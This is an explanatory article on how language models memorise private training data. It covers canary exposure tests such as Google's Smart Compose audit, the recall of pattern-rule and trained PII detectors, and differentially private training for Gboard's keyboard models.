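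The researchers also tried three common forms of regularisation, adjustments meant to make a model generalise better. Weight decay keeps the parameters small, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and quantization stores the parameters with less precision. The search could still extract the secrets whichever one they used. Only differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model, brought exposure close to chance, though it made the model somewhat less accurate.

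Ordinary training choices changed how much a model memorised. On a small LSTM with 200 units per layer, raising the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) from 16 to 128 raised exposure from 9.0 to 32.5, although both versions predicted unseen text about equally well. Larger networks of the same design also memorised more. At a batch size of 128, exposure was 9.9 with 50 units per layer and 35.4 with 250.

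Designs are harder to compare. A word-level model 80 times as large as the original character-level one memorised the nine-digit number less thoroughly. Its exposure was 25 when each digit was a separate word and 12 when the digits were spelled out in English. Among networks of equal size, LSTMs and the similar GRUs had exposures of 35 to 38, compared with 18 to 24 for convolutional designs, which also predicted text less well.

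Developers can use such differences to choose a model. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary five times in a 500 MB subset of Wikipedia and trained a leading word-level model with many different settings. The most accurate version had memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, but others were nearly as accurate and had much lower exposure. The researchers suggest ruling out any model if another is both more accurate and less exposed. Without a canary test, a developer comparing only accuracy would have no reason to choose a model with lower exposure.

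The problem also affected translation models. The researchers added a sentence containing a social security number, with its translation, to a training set of about 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences. The model's exposure for the number was about 10 when the training set contained one copy of the pair, and the model memorised the number completely when there were four.

### The Smart Compose test

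Google tested Gmail's Smart Compose by inserting canaries into the training data between one and 10,000 times and training the full model on about a billion sequences. Because the model worked with whole words, each canary was a sequence of five or seven random words. The first two and last two words served as known context, and the one or three words between them were the secret.

Canaries that made up one in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Exposure began to rise when a canary approached one in a million, or about 1,000 copies. At 10,000 copies, it reached only about 10, which Carlini and colleagues judged too low for their search to extract the canary. They attribute the low exposure partly to the amount of data, which allowed Google to train in a single pass. The small newspaper model, by contrast, was trained on its canary again in every pass.

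An exposure of 10 means different things for different formats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, three missing words allow 125 trillion combinations, and more than 100 billion of them still rank ahead of a secret with an exposure of 10. If only one word is missing, a secret with the same exposure ranks in about the top 50.

Later work supports the idea that a large training set dilutes a secret. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted biographies, book passages and other texts up to 256 times each. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was in the larger training set. Because the researchers assigned the number of copies at random, they could attribute the difference to frequency rather than to some texts being easier to memorise. In further runs,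 models forgot sensitive text that appeared only early in training.

Dilution works only if the number of copies stays fixed while the collection grows, but people routinely repeat many private details. Someone who sends 20 emails each working day with a phone number at the bottom produces 10,000 copies of it in two years, as many as the most frequent Smart Compose canary. Google's masking and limited vocabulary should have kept most such numbers out of the English model, but not a repeated phrase made of common words. Such a phrase may also leak more easily than the test suggests, because ordinary English needs less memorisation than random words to appear as a suggestion.

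Carlini and colleagues do not treat scale as sufficient protection either. They propose using the test results to limit how often unique sequences may occur and how much any small group of users can contribute. *The Secret Sharer* also reports that exposure became part of Smart Compose's regression tests, which check that a change has not caused a new fault. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends repeated canaries for testing secrets that small groups share, because testers can repeat a made-up secret without making any real user's data more vulnerable.

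### How the choice of canary affects the result

The method spread beyond Gmail. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) credits exposure with influencing audits of production systems and the adoption of TensorFlow Privacy, a software library for private training. Google's release of its language model PaLM 2 included tests of whether anyone could recover planted canaries. As more developers relied on such tests, it mattered more whether a low reading for a canary means that real secrets are safe.

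*The Secret Sharer* reports that the choice of opening words made little difference to a number's exposure, but the punctuation inside the number mattered. After ten passes, average exposure was 6.1 for a plain number, 9.5 for one with two dashes, as in a social security number, and 11.1 for one with a dash between every pair of neighbouring digits. A tester who plants plain numbers may therefore underestimate the risk to numbers that people write in groups.

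Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI found much larger effects in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). They fine-tuned existing models on pairs of inputs and desired responses, training the models to predict only the responses. Each canary was a four-digit code attached to a made-up person. The code always appeared in the response, but they varied whether it also appeared in the input. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible exposure was 13.29.

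In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. When the input contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies of each canary. When the input had "[redacted]" in its place, the median reached the maximum by 16 copies. The researchers then gave the model trained with visible codes inputs containing a different code, and it reproduced the new code every time. It had learned to copy whatever code the input contained, which did not require memorising any particular one.

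This also matters for masking. If a company fine-tunes an assistant on customer messages and staff replies, a customer's card number may appear in both. If the detector masks the number in the message but misses it in the reply, it recreates the conditions in which Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the strongest memorisation. The assistant can no longer copy the number from the message, so training pushes it to associate the number with the customer's name and other details. Masking one copy could then be worse than masking neither. Ordinary completion training is less prone to this effect, because the model also has to predict the first mention of a number, when there is nothing to copy.

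Exposure also depended on when in training the canaries appeared. In a small model trained to rewrite emails, moving eight copies of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. But when the bank model's updates became smaller as training went on, which is common practice, early canaries had the higher median exposure, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones.

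Canaries affected one another's exposure. In the bank model, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries had four copies, but reached the maximum when others had more copies. Google's Smart Compose test also used both rare and frequent canaries. If the same effect occurs in that kind of model, it would have raised the measured exposure of the rare canaries, which makes their negligible exposure more reassuring.

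Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low reading under one set of conditions is not enough to show low risk under another. They advise developers to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and to vary the timing and mix of canaries. Carlini had already described exposure as a lower bound on memorisation. A high reading proves that a model has retained the canary, but a low one may only mean that the test used the wrong method to extract it.

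### Filter lists and a failed attempt to find secrets automatically

A canary test measures how readily a model memorises secrets, but it does not locate the real secrets in the training text. To find and remove those, developers at the time mostly relied on filter lists, which deleted anything matching a known pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row. Carlini and colleagues say developers should filter at every opportunity, but that filtering is not a complete defence because no list can anticipate every format, typing error or kind of secret. A rule for sixteen digits will miss a card number spelled out in words or typed with a letter O in place of a zero.

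They therefore tried to find secrets without describing them in advance. They split the training text into two non-overlapping parts, trained a model on each, and scored every sentence with both models. Ordinary sentences should get similar scores, because both models have learned the same general English. A sentence containing a secret should get clearly different scores, because only the model trained on that sentence can have memorised the secret. They planned to delete every sentence with such a difference.

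The method missed some secrets, and the researchers did not consider it reliable. One weakness of its design is that a secret can occur in both parts of the text. Both models can then memorise it, their scores will agree, and the sentence will stay in the training data. The secrets that people repeat most are the most likely to appear in both parts and the easiest for a model to memorise.

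## From filter lists to trained detectors: how sensitive fields are found and how many are missed, 2018 to 2026

Developers have added detectors to find the sensitive fields that filter lists miss. These detectors learn from labelled examples what a name or an account number looks like in context. Developers still use pattern rules because they are fast and work well on fixed formats.

An invented message to a shop's support desk can show what each stage of a masking pipeline adds:

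> hi its maria keler, you charged card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice for order 6200 4815 0937 2264. my husband Bear will ring you, hes the only vet in Marlowby. pin is four one nine two

### Pattern rules and the Luhn check

A pattern rule describes the shape of a field. A rule for sixteen digits in a row misses the card number in this message because the number contains spaces. A looser rule that allows a space or dash between digits finds it but also reports the order number. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, also point out that card numbers have 12 to 19 digits, so a rule for sixteen misses some of them.

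A checksum can separate most card numbers from other long numbers. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer chooses so that the whole number passes a sum called the Luhn check:

1. Start with the second-last digit and, moving left, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

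Payment companies use the card number in the message for testing. Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives an 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. The order number adds up to 63 and fails, so the pipeline can leave it unmasked.

A random sixteen-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing the Luhn check. The check never doubles the last digit, so for any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10. If a shop's records contain a million sixteen-digit order numbers with no check digit of their own, about 100,000 will pass and be wrongly reported as card numbers. Nearby words can settle many of those cases. Under the labelling rules in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), even 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes the check, does not count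 as a card number if the text calls it an order number.

The check can also cause misses. Changing any one digit of a valid number makes it fail, so a pipeline that masks only passing numbers will leave a card number with one mistyped digit in the training text. Anyone who finds that number and suspects one wrong digit has only sixteen candidates to try, because each of the sixteen digits has exactly one replacement that makes the number pass. Maria Keller's card number in the email from the first section would also have stayed in the text, because it adds up to 81. Hsu and Berlin, who work at the network company Cisco, therefore built their detector to flag anything presented as a card number and left checksums to later rules.

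### Taggers and language models as detectors

Names have no checksum or fixed format, so developers find them with a named-entity tagger, a model trained on text in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. Lukas and colleagues combined a tagger called Flair with Presidio, an open-source program originally from Microsoft that uses both pattern rules and its own tagger. The combination covered 21 kinds of field.

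A tagger relies on clues such as capital letters, which "maria keler" lacks. It may recognise "maria" as a common first name and miss the misspelt surname, which would leave "[NAME] keler" in the text. The nickname "Bear" has a capital letter, but it is also an ordinary word.

A language model can make more use of the surrounding sentence. Developers can ask a chatbot model to list the personal details in a text, or they can convert a smaller language model into a detector. OpenAI built Privacy Filter the second way, training a model to predict the next token and then replacing its output layer so that it labels each token instead. One of the 33 possible labels marks ordinary text. The rest are divided among eight categories, each with four labels for a token that begins a field, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole field. A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels,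 so that a field cannot end before it has begun.

The conversion also lets Privacy Filter use words that come later, so it can draw on 128 tokens on either side. This helps with a sentence such as "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", where the explanation follows the number.

If the language model catches the surname and the spelled-out PIN but not the nickname, the pipeline replaces what it has found and produces:

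> hi its [NAME], you charged card [CARD NUMBER] twice for order 6200 4815 0937 2264. my husband Bear will ring you, hes the only vet in [PLACE]. pin is [SECRET]

Finally, people read a random sample of the masked text. They have to read the whole sample, not just the placeholders, because nothing marks a missed field. A small sample can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that misses one field in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misses in a sample of 300 fields, yet it would leave 10,000 fields exposed in a million.

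### Why names are harder to find than card numbers

Card numbers are easier to detect than names because they have a limited range of lengths and a check digit, and people usually write a word like "card" beside them. Names vary by language and culture, and many are also ordinary words. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's detector on a wide range of texts and found a similar pattern. He used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of real fields that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its reports that are correct). The average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. Account numbers, which include card numbers, averaged 0.59, partly because many kinds have no common format.

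A regular format helps only if other things do not share it. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on short invented examples, with and without words that explained what the field was:

| Field | Recall with no explanation | Recall with an explanation before the field |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% |
| Person's name | 89% | 99% |
| Account number | 80% | 100% |
| Password or other secret | 36% | 71% |
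| Phone number | 32% | 92% |
| Postal address | 21% | 41% |

An email address is recognisable anywhere, but a phone number without context can look like many other kinds of number. The context also has to be close by. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number only much later. The detector found fewer of these numbers as the distance between the explanation and the number grew.

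Pattern rules miss account details written in words, such as "pin is four one nine two". A language model can recognise them, but not reliably. Privacy Filter's recall was 67 per cent when OpenAI tested it on digits spelled out as words.

Facts that identify someone only in combination are the hardest to find. "The only vet in Marlowby" contains no personal name or number, but it identifies the vet to anyone who knows the place. Masking the place name helps, but a neighbouring sentence may supply it again. Pilán and colleagues found that their detector missed demographic details and miscellaneous facts more often than names, because such details can be worded in almost any way. It also had trouble with organisations. The name of a regional court, for example, may reveal roughly where a person lives, and even human annotators often disagreed about whether to mask it.

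### Recall on clinical notes and court cases

To show that masking is incomplete, Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 97 per cent for names and 80 per cent for care-unit numbers in clinical notes, figures they credit to a 2022 paper by Vakili and colleagues. On the Text Anonymization Benchmark, they cite recall of 84 to 93 per cent for a tagger trained on the benchmark's annotations and 77 per cent for one trained without them.

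The benchmark is a set of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Law students marked the passages that would have to be masked to conceal a particular person's identity, so a detector gets no credit for simply masking every name or date. The range of 84 to 93 per cent seems to come from one set of experiments in which Pilán and colleagues varied the penalty for a miss during training. When a miss counted the same as a false alarm, recall was 84.7 per cent and precision 92.9 per cent. When a miss counted ten times as much, recall rose to 93.7 per cent and precision fell to 76.7 per cent. The range therefore reflects a choice about how much to mask as well as the model's ability.

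The 77 per cent figure appears to belong to a different program, Presidio, with its detection of organisations switched on. Not having trained on the annotated court cases does not fully explain Presidio's lower recall, because a general-purpose tagger that had not trained on them either found 91 per cent of the marked passages. However, more than half of what that tagger masked did not need masking.

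Overall recall can also hide the most serious misses. With its default settings, Presidio found about 70 per cent of the marked passages but fully masked only about 45 per cent of direct identifiers. It missed every court case number, which anyone can look up to find the applicant. The general-purpose tagger caught those numbers only because it happened to have a category for numerals. The benchmark's own trained model masked every direct identifier in the held-out test cases, with an overall recall of 92 per cent.

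In a million sensitive fields, these rates would leave the following numbers unmasked:

| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Fields left in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Names in clinical notes | 30,000 |
| 93% | Court cases, trained tagger, upper figure | 70,000 |
| 84% | Court cases, trained tagger, lower figure | 160,000 |
| 80% | Care-unit numbers in clinical notes | 200,000 |
| 77% | Court cases, apparently Presidio | 230,000 |

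A text-completion model will not memorise every sensitive field that a detector misses, but the missed fields may be concentrated among the same people. OpenAI warns that detectors are more likely to miss names that were rare in their training data. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it in all of one person's emails, leaving many copies of it in the text used to train the completion model.

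### Three open detectors on 17,000 sentences

Singh and Narayanan tested three freely available detectors on more varied fields than the usual benchmarks contain. The detectors were Presidio; Piiranha, a tagger trained on artificial examples; and StarPII, which its developers had trained to find personal details in source code. The researchers collected formats for 16 kinds of field from India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, then had a language model write short texts around the fields, about 17,000 of which were usable.

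Half of the design tested the effect of context. Some texts named the kind of field, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and others left it out, as in "Order was delivered to 209011". The table shows how often each detector found nothing at all, first with the kind of field named and then without:

| Type of difficulty | Piiranha | Presidio | StarPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mention | 22% / 39% | 3% / 12% | 54% / 91% |
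| Several possible meanings | 35% / 56% | 9% / 21% | 71% / 98% |
| Typing errors and clutter | 7% / 12% | 1% / 3% | 26% / 56% |
| New or disguised forms | 9% / 21% | 1% / 6% | 33% / 70% |
| More than one language | 21% / 39% | 0.9% / 1% | 36% / 79% |
| Deliberately misleading text | 19% / 24% | 4% / 7% | 69% / 81% |

Ambiguity caused the most blanks in nearly every column, and every detector did worse when the kind of field was left out. StarPII's high figures mostly reflect its use on text it was not built for.

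These percentages understate the number of missed fields because they count only texts in which a detector found nothing. Every text contained at least one sensitive field, so a blank result is always a miss, but a detector could avoid a blank by flagging any item, even the wrong one. That may explain why texts with typing errors look easier than plain ones. Many texts contained extra personal details, which may have given detectors more chances to flag something.

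Presidio did worst on texts with card numbers, finding nothing in 18 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of texts with names. This seems to contradict the idea that card numbers are easy to find. The variety of lengths probably contributed, and the artificial data may have too. Real card numbers pass the Luhn check, but if a language model makes up card numbers without calculating the check digit, about nine in ten will fail, and a detector that applies the check will ignore those.

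Overall, the detectors also gave the wrong label to 67 per cent of the fields they found. These errors matter little if every field gets the same placeholder, since the value is removed either way, but they matter more in a system that treats fields differently, for example by blocking tax numbers but only logging phone numbers.

### Detectors released in 2026

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. OpenAI reported a token-level recall of 98 per cent and precision of 94 per cent on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of artificial texts in six European languages. At that recall, the filter would miss about 20,000 of every million sensitive tokens. Recall for whole fields ranged from 94 per cent in Dutch to 97 per cent in French.

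Unusual formats lowered these scores. OpenAI wrote further examples in which the sensitive field was still readable to a person but no longer looked standard:

| How the field was written | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces in odd places | 63% | 70% |
| Digits as words | 67% | 72% |
| Letters in the phonetic alphabet | 69% | 27% |
| Broken over several lines | 81% | 45% |
| Look-alike characters | 91% | 82% |
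| "at" and "dot" in place of symbols | 98% | 56% |

Precision was lowest for the phonetic alphabet because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

Uppala independently tested Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages without adapting it to any of them. Recall was about 82 per cent on invented medical and legal questions, 70 per cent on a general collection of artificial documents and 49 per cent on English financial texts. In the financial texts, the model detected formatted numbers well but missed details in running prose, such as employers and benefits. It still had a higher F1 score than Presidio on every collection of personal data where Uppala compared the two.

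Results for other languages depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own artificial examples, recall ranged from 80 per cent in Hausa to 93 per cent in Portuguese, with 89 per cent in Russian and 86 per cent in Arabic. Uppala found F1 scores of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Persian, and an average of 0.21 for languages in Latin script. But that part of his test used names from encyclopaedia-style text, and many probably belonged to public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is designed to leave unmasked. The gap between scripts is still a warning, because the test used the same kind of text for every language.

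Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 kinds of field. They grouped the fields by sensitivity. The most sensitive group included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth:

| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive fields |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER, a tagger whose users name the categories | 42% |
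| Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic | 77% |

Presidio has no usable rule for many of these fields. Privacy Filter's score came largely from its broad category for account and identity numbers, and it did poorly on subjects such as religion. The general models also did best on partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent of those and Presidio 2 per cent. Scores on a third group, disguised mentions, can understate how well all the detectors work, because the group includes placeholders such as "[NAME]", which expose nothing if missed.

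Cisco's detector, which Hsu and Berlin described in October 2026, covers only 12 kinds of field, which have fairly regular formats. They trained it on 1.12 million examples from 77 public collections, which a language model had relabelled according to one set of written definitions. To compare it with other detectors, they adjusted each one to raise a false alarm for a given kind of field in at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This limit makes the recall figures more useful to a developer, because any detector can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything.

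Under that limit, Cisco's detector flagged 97.6 per cent of the texts containing a card number in one multilingual benchmark, while two versions of GLiNER flagged 69 and 57 per cent. Recall for card, social security and tax numbers combined was between 97 and 100 per cent in six European languages but only 65 per cent in Hindi and Telugu.

Cisco's detector had an advantage because Hsu and Berlin graded it by the same definitions they had used to train it. When they graded every detector by the benchmarks' original labels, Cisco's still had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons, down from 11. But its recall for social security numbers in the multilingual benchmark fell from 92 to 24 per cent. Its output had not changed, so a recall figure means little without the definition of what the detector was supposed to find. The original labels counted many strings as sensitive even though nothing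 in the text showed what they were. For example, the benchmark's creators had labelled "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number.

### Masking too much

A detector can reach 100 per cent recall by masking every word, so developers also have to check whether it masks text unnecessarily. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an apparently unintended example. In its sample email, the filter masks the names and contact details but also a product's launch date, September 18, 2026. The date reveals nothing about a private person, and an assistant trained on emails masked this way would have fewer examples of how people write about schedules.

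In court cases, a detector that masks every name, place and organisation also removes judges, laws and public bodies that do not help identify the applicant. Pilán and colleagues note that this makes the text less useful and harder to read. However, low precision does not always mean that masking has damaged the text. Only about a third of the details Privacy Filter flagged in Uppala's medical and legal questions counted as correct, but that benchmark labels only details about the person asking, so a relative's name counted as a false alarm even though a developer might well want to mask it.

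Lukas and colleagues measured how masking affected a completion model trained on court cases. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that remain at each step (lower is better), was 9 after training on the original text and 16 after training on masked text. Most of that difference is the intended effect of masking, since a model that never saw the names cannot predict them. When the researchers also masked the personal details in the first model's output, its perplexity rose to 14. The remaining gap, from 14 to 16, is a better estimate of how much masking worsened predictions for the rest of the text.

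Developers can adjust the balance between missed fields and false alarms. Privacy Filter has settings that make it mask longer stretches of text or fewer stretches, and users can change these settings without retraining it. A developer might accept many false alarms for card numbers, from which a model learns little, but fewer for dates and places.

### The practical case for masking

Masking takes little computation compared with training a large model. Hsu and Berlin's detector processed about 60 texts a second on one graphics processor, or roughly five million a day. At that speed, 100 processors would need about 16 days to process the 8 billion messages Google collected for Smart Compose. Privacy Filter processed about six texts a second in the same test, which is still practical for smaller collections.

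Masking also fits easily into existing systems, because a developer can mask text once and use the result to train any kind of model without changing the training method. OpenAI uses a version of Privacy Filter in its own work. The public version is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask its messages before they leave its machines.

Detectors improve quickly when trained on examples of the text they will handle. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score on a collection of medical and legal questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the available examples. Uppala found that an older multilingual model overtook the unadapted Privacy Filter after training on 100 labelled customer-support texts in French, German or Spanish. A company with an unusual kind of customer number may gain more from labelling a few hundred of its own messages than from waiting for a better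 general detector.

Masking works best on some of the fields that do the most harm if leaked, which is the strongest argument for it. A stranger can use a card number at once but can seldom do much with a first name alone. A pipeline that masked card numbers at the 97.6 per cent rate of Cisco's detector would remove 976,000 in a million from the training text and leave 24,000.

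## From 2018: limiting what a model can learn from any one person

Masking protects only the fields a detector finds, but differential privacy does not depend on detection. Developers leave the text as it is and change the training procedure so that any one message, or any one person's messages, can have only a limited effect on the finished model. The same limit applies to a card number, a misspelt name and the phrase "the only vet in Marlowby".

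### The guarantee for one message

Take two training sets that are identical except that only one contains Maria Keller's email. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any group S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

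S could be all the models that complete "my card" with her number. Training on her email then makes such a model at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance, δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, and regardless of what an attacker already knows about her.

The factor e^ε is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the secret is to guess. The table shows the highest success rates that the guarantee allows, ignoring δ:

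| Attacker's task | Without the email in training | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a random nine-digit number at the first attempt | 1 in a billion | 1 in 368 million | 1 in 335,000 |
| Pick the right name from ten equally likely ones | 10% | 27% | 99.97% |
| Tell whether the email was in the training data | 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore protects a long random number, but it guarantees almost no protection against an attacker who is guessing from a short list of names.

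The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one random record out of a million would meet the definition with an ε close to 0 and a δ of about one in a million. Carlini and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of records, and used 10⁻⁹ in their experiments.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to meet the definition is differentially private gradient descent. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to make a training example more probable. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. Private training works as follows:

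1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C by multiplying it by C / length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every parameter's total, and divide by the batch size. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.
4. Update the parameters with this noisy average.

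Suppose C is 1, z is 1 and the batch holds 1,000 messages. The digits in Maria Keller's email are hard to predict, so its gradient is unusually long, say 40 in length. Without clipping, it would contribute 0.04 to the average. Clipping cuts that to 0.001, and the noise in each parameter is also about 0.001, so nobody looking at the update could reliably tell whether her email was in the batch. If 500 of the messages end with "Kind regards" and their gradients all point the same way, together they contribute up to 0.5, which is 500 times the noise, so the model still learns the phrase.

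A message that appears repeatedly has more influence. If her email is in 100 of 10,000 updates, its contributions can add up to 0.1. The noise from all 10,000 updates also comes to about 0.1, because it partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of their number. Developers use a program called a privacy accountant to track how ε grows during training. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) includes a calculation for a million users, with about 1,000 in each round, in which ε was 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 8.13 after a million.

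### The canary experiment with private training

Carlini and colleagues repeated their newspaper experiment with this method. They planted one canary, made 100 passes over the text and varied the noise. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text:

| ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
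| 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

With private training, exposure stayed between 1.1 and 3.2, and the search could no longer extract the canary. The six readings averaged 2.2, a little above the 1.44 expected for a canary the model has not memorised, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The best private model's test loss was about 10 per cent higher than the ordinary model's according to the paper, though the figures in its table give just under 8 per cent. But its ε was a billion, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. At ε = 5.26 the loss was 21 per cent higher, and at ε = 0.65 it was 44 per cent higher. Developers who quote the small drop in quality together with the mathematical guarantee are combining results from two different models.

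Still, the results at very large ε suggest that clipping and a little noise can stop a model from memorising a rare string, even when ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The calculated ε is an upper limit on the privacy loss, and Carlini and colleagues note that measured losses are often orders of magnitude smaller. But the evidence at very large ε comes from only one canary in a small model, and a different canary or a better attack might reveal more memorisation.

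Later tests on predictive text also favoured differential privacy. In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022), it reliably prevented memorisation, while most of the tested defences that carry no formal guarantee were largely ineffective. The exception was L2 regularisation (weight decay), but it had made no difference to exposure in the newspaper experiment, so a developer who relies on it would need to test it on their own model.

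### Protecting a message or protecting a person

The "record" in the definition can be a sentence, a message or everything one person has written, and the choice matters as much as ε. If Maria Keller puts her phone number at the bottom of 20 emails and training guarantees ε = 1 for each email, the guarantee for all 20 together is only ε = 20, which allows a factor of 485 million.

McMahan and colleagues therefore treated each user's entire history as a single record. Their method builds on federated learning. The training program clips each phone's whole update, averages it with the others and adds noise. Someone who has typed a number 10,000 times can move the model no further in one round than someone who has typed it once.

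"Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models" tested private training on a public dataset with 763,430 users. With ordinary training, the model predicted the next word correctly 17.5 per cent of the time. Private training matched that accuracy with ε = 4.6 per user and δ = 10⁻⁹, but took about 60 times as much computing because it needed about 5,000 users in each of 4,980 rounds, compared with 100 users in each of 4,120. With more noise and fewer users per round, ε fell to 2.0 and accuracy to 16.3 per cent.

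Having more users would improve privacy. McMahan and colleagues calculated that the same training on 100 million users would give ε = 1.2, because each person would take part in far fewer rounds. They also suggested starting from a model trained on public text to reduce the extra computing, an approach Google later adopted for its keyboard.

### Secrets that many people repeat

Per-user protection assumes that a person's secrets appear only in that person's own text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives several counterexamples. In one, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, so deleting everything Alice wrote would leave the news in Bob's messages. In another, an Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague, although she did not work there and had no account from which she could remove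 it.

The wife's number would still have some protection if only her husband typed it, because limiting his influence on the model also limits what the model can learn about her number. The guarantee weakens as more people repeat a secret. With ε = 1 per user, two people who write the same address can raise the probability of a result by a factor of 7.4, five people by a factor of 148, and 20 people by a factor of 485 million. With 20 people, the guarantee no longer usefully protects the address, although each person's own messages still have the promised protection.

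This weakness is hard to remove because private training relies on repetition to distinguish useful patterns from personal details. In the batch of 1,000 messages, 500 employees who write the company's card number can have the same effect as 500 strangers who write "Kind regards". Smart Reply's frequency threshold had the same problem with a project name that a whole company used.

Requiring more people to have used a phrase before a model may learn it does not solve the problem either. Brown and colleagues point to the Panama Papers, leaked financial records that more than 300 journalists discussed in confidence for a year before publishing. A threshold high enough to protect their emails would also exclude many harmless expressions from specialised fields. Deleting duplicates would not help much, because people can discuss the same secret in completely different words.

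For these reasons, Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly intended for public use. That would protect Alice better than any choice of ε, but it would also rule out training keyboards on messages. A developer who uses private messages can remove part of the remaining risk by also masking sensitive fields in them. A detector that recognises card numbers can remove a company's card number wherever it appears, however many employees have typed it.

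### Google's keyboard models

Google began to apply these methods to Gboard before it could prove a privacy guarantee. In 2020 Ramaswamy and colleagues used clipping and noise to train a next-word model for large-scale use. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, the model withstood canary extraction and predicted the next word correctly more often than an n-gram baseline. But proving a strong guarantee required choosing phones uniformly at random in each round, which Google could not do because phones were available only part of the time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), therefore describe the 2020 work as tested for privacy but without a formal guarantee.

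A newer algorithm, DP-FTRL, removed the need for random selection. It adds noise to the running total of updates, and its guarantee depends on how often the same phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. Google put a timer on each phone to keep it from rejoining training too soon. The first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, appeared in 2022. By 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal guarantee, and Google required one for every future launch of a Gboard neural language model.

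The guarantee applies to each device separately, so a person who types on both a phone and a tablet has weaker protection. Google states most of its guarantees in zCDP, another measure of privacy loss for which lower is also better. Xu and colleagues also give ε for seven models that rank possible words as the user types, and it ranges from 5.1 to 9.6 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A zCDP of 0.89, for example, corresponds to an ε of about 9.

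Each next-word model trained on 6,500 phones per round, after initial training on public web pages. Google compared the new models with the old ones in live use:

| Next-word model | Estimated devices | zCDP | Model it replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 0.48 | n-gram | +12.5% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 1.86 | n-gram | +7.8% |
| English, US | 13 million | 1.31 | neural, not private | +0.1% |
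| English, India | 7.7 million | 1.14 | neural, not private | +0.4% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 0.45 | neural, not private | +0.3% |

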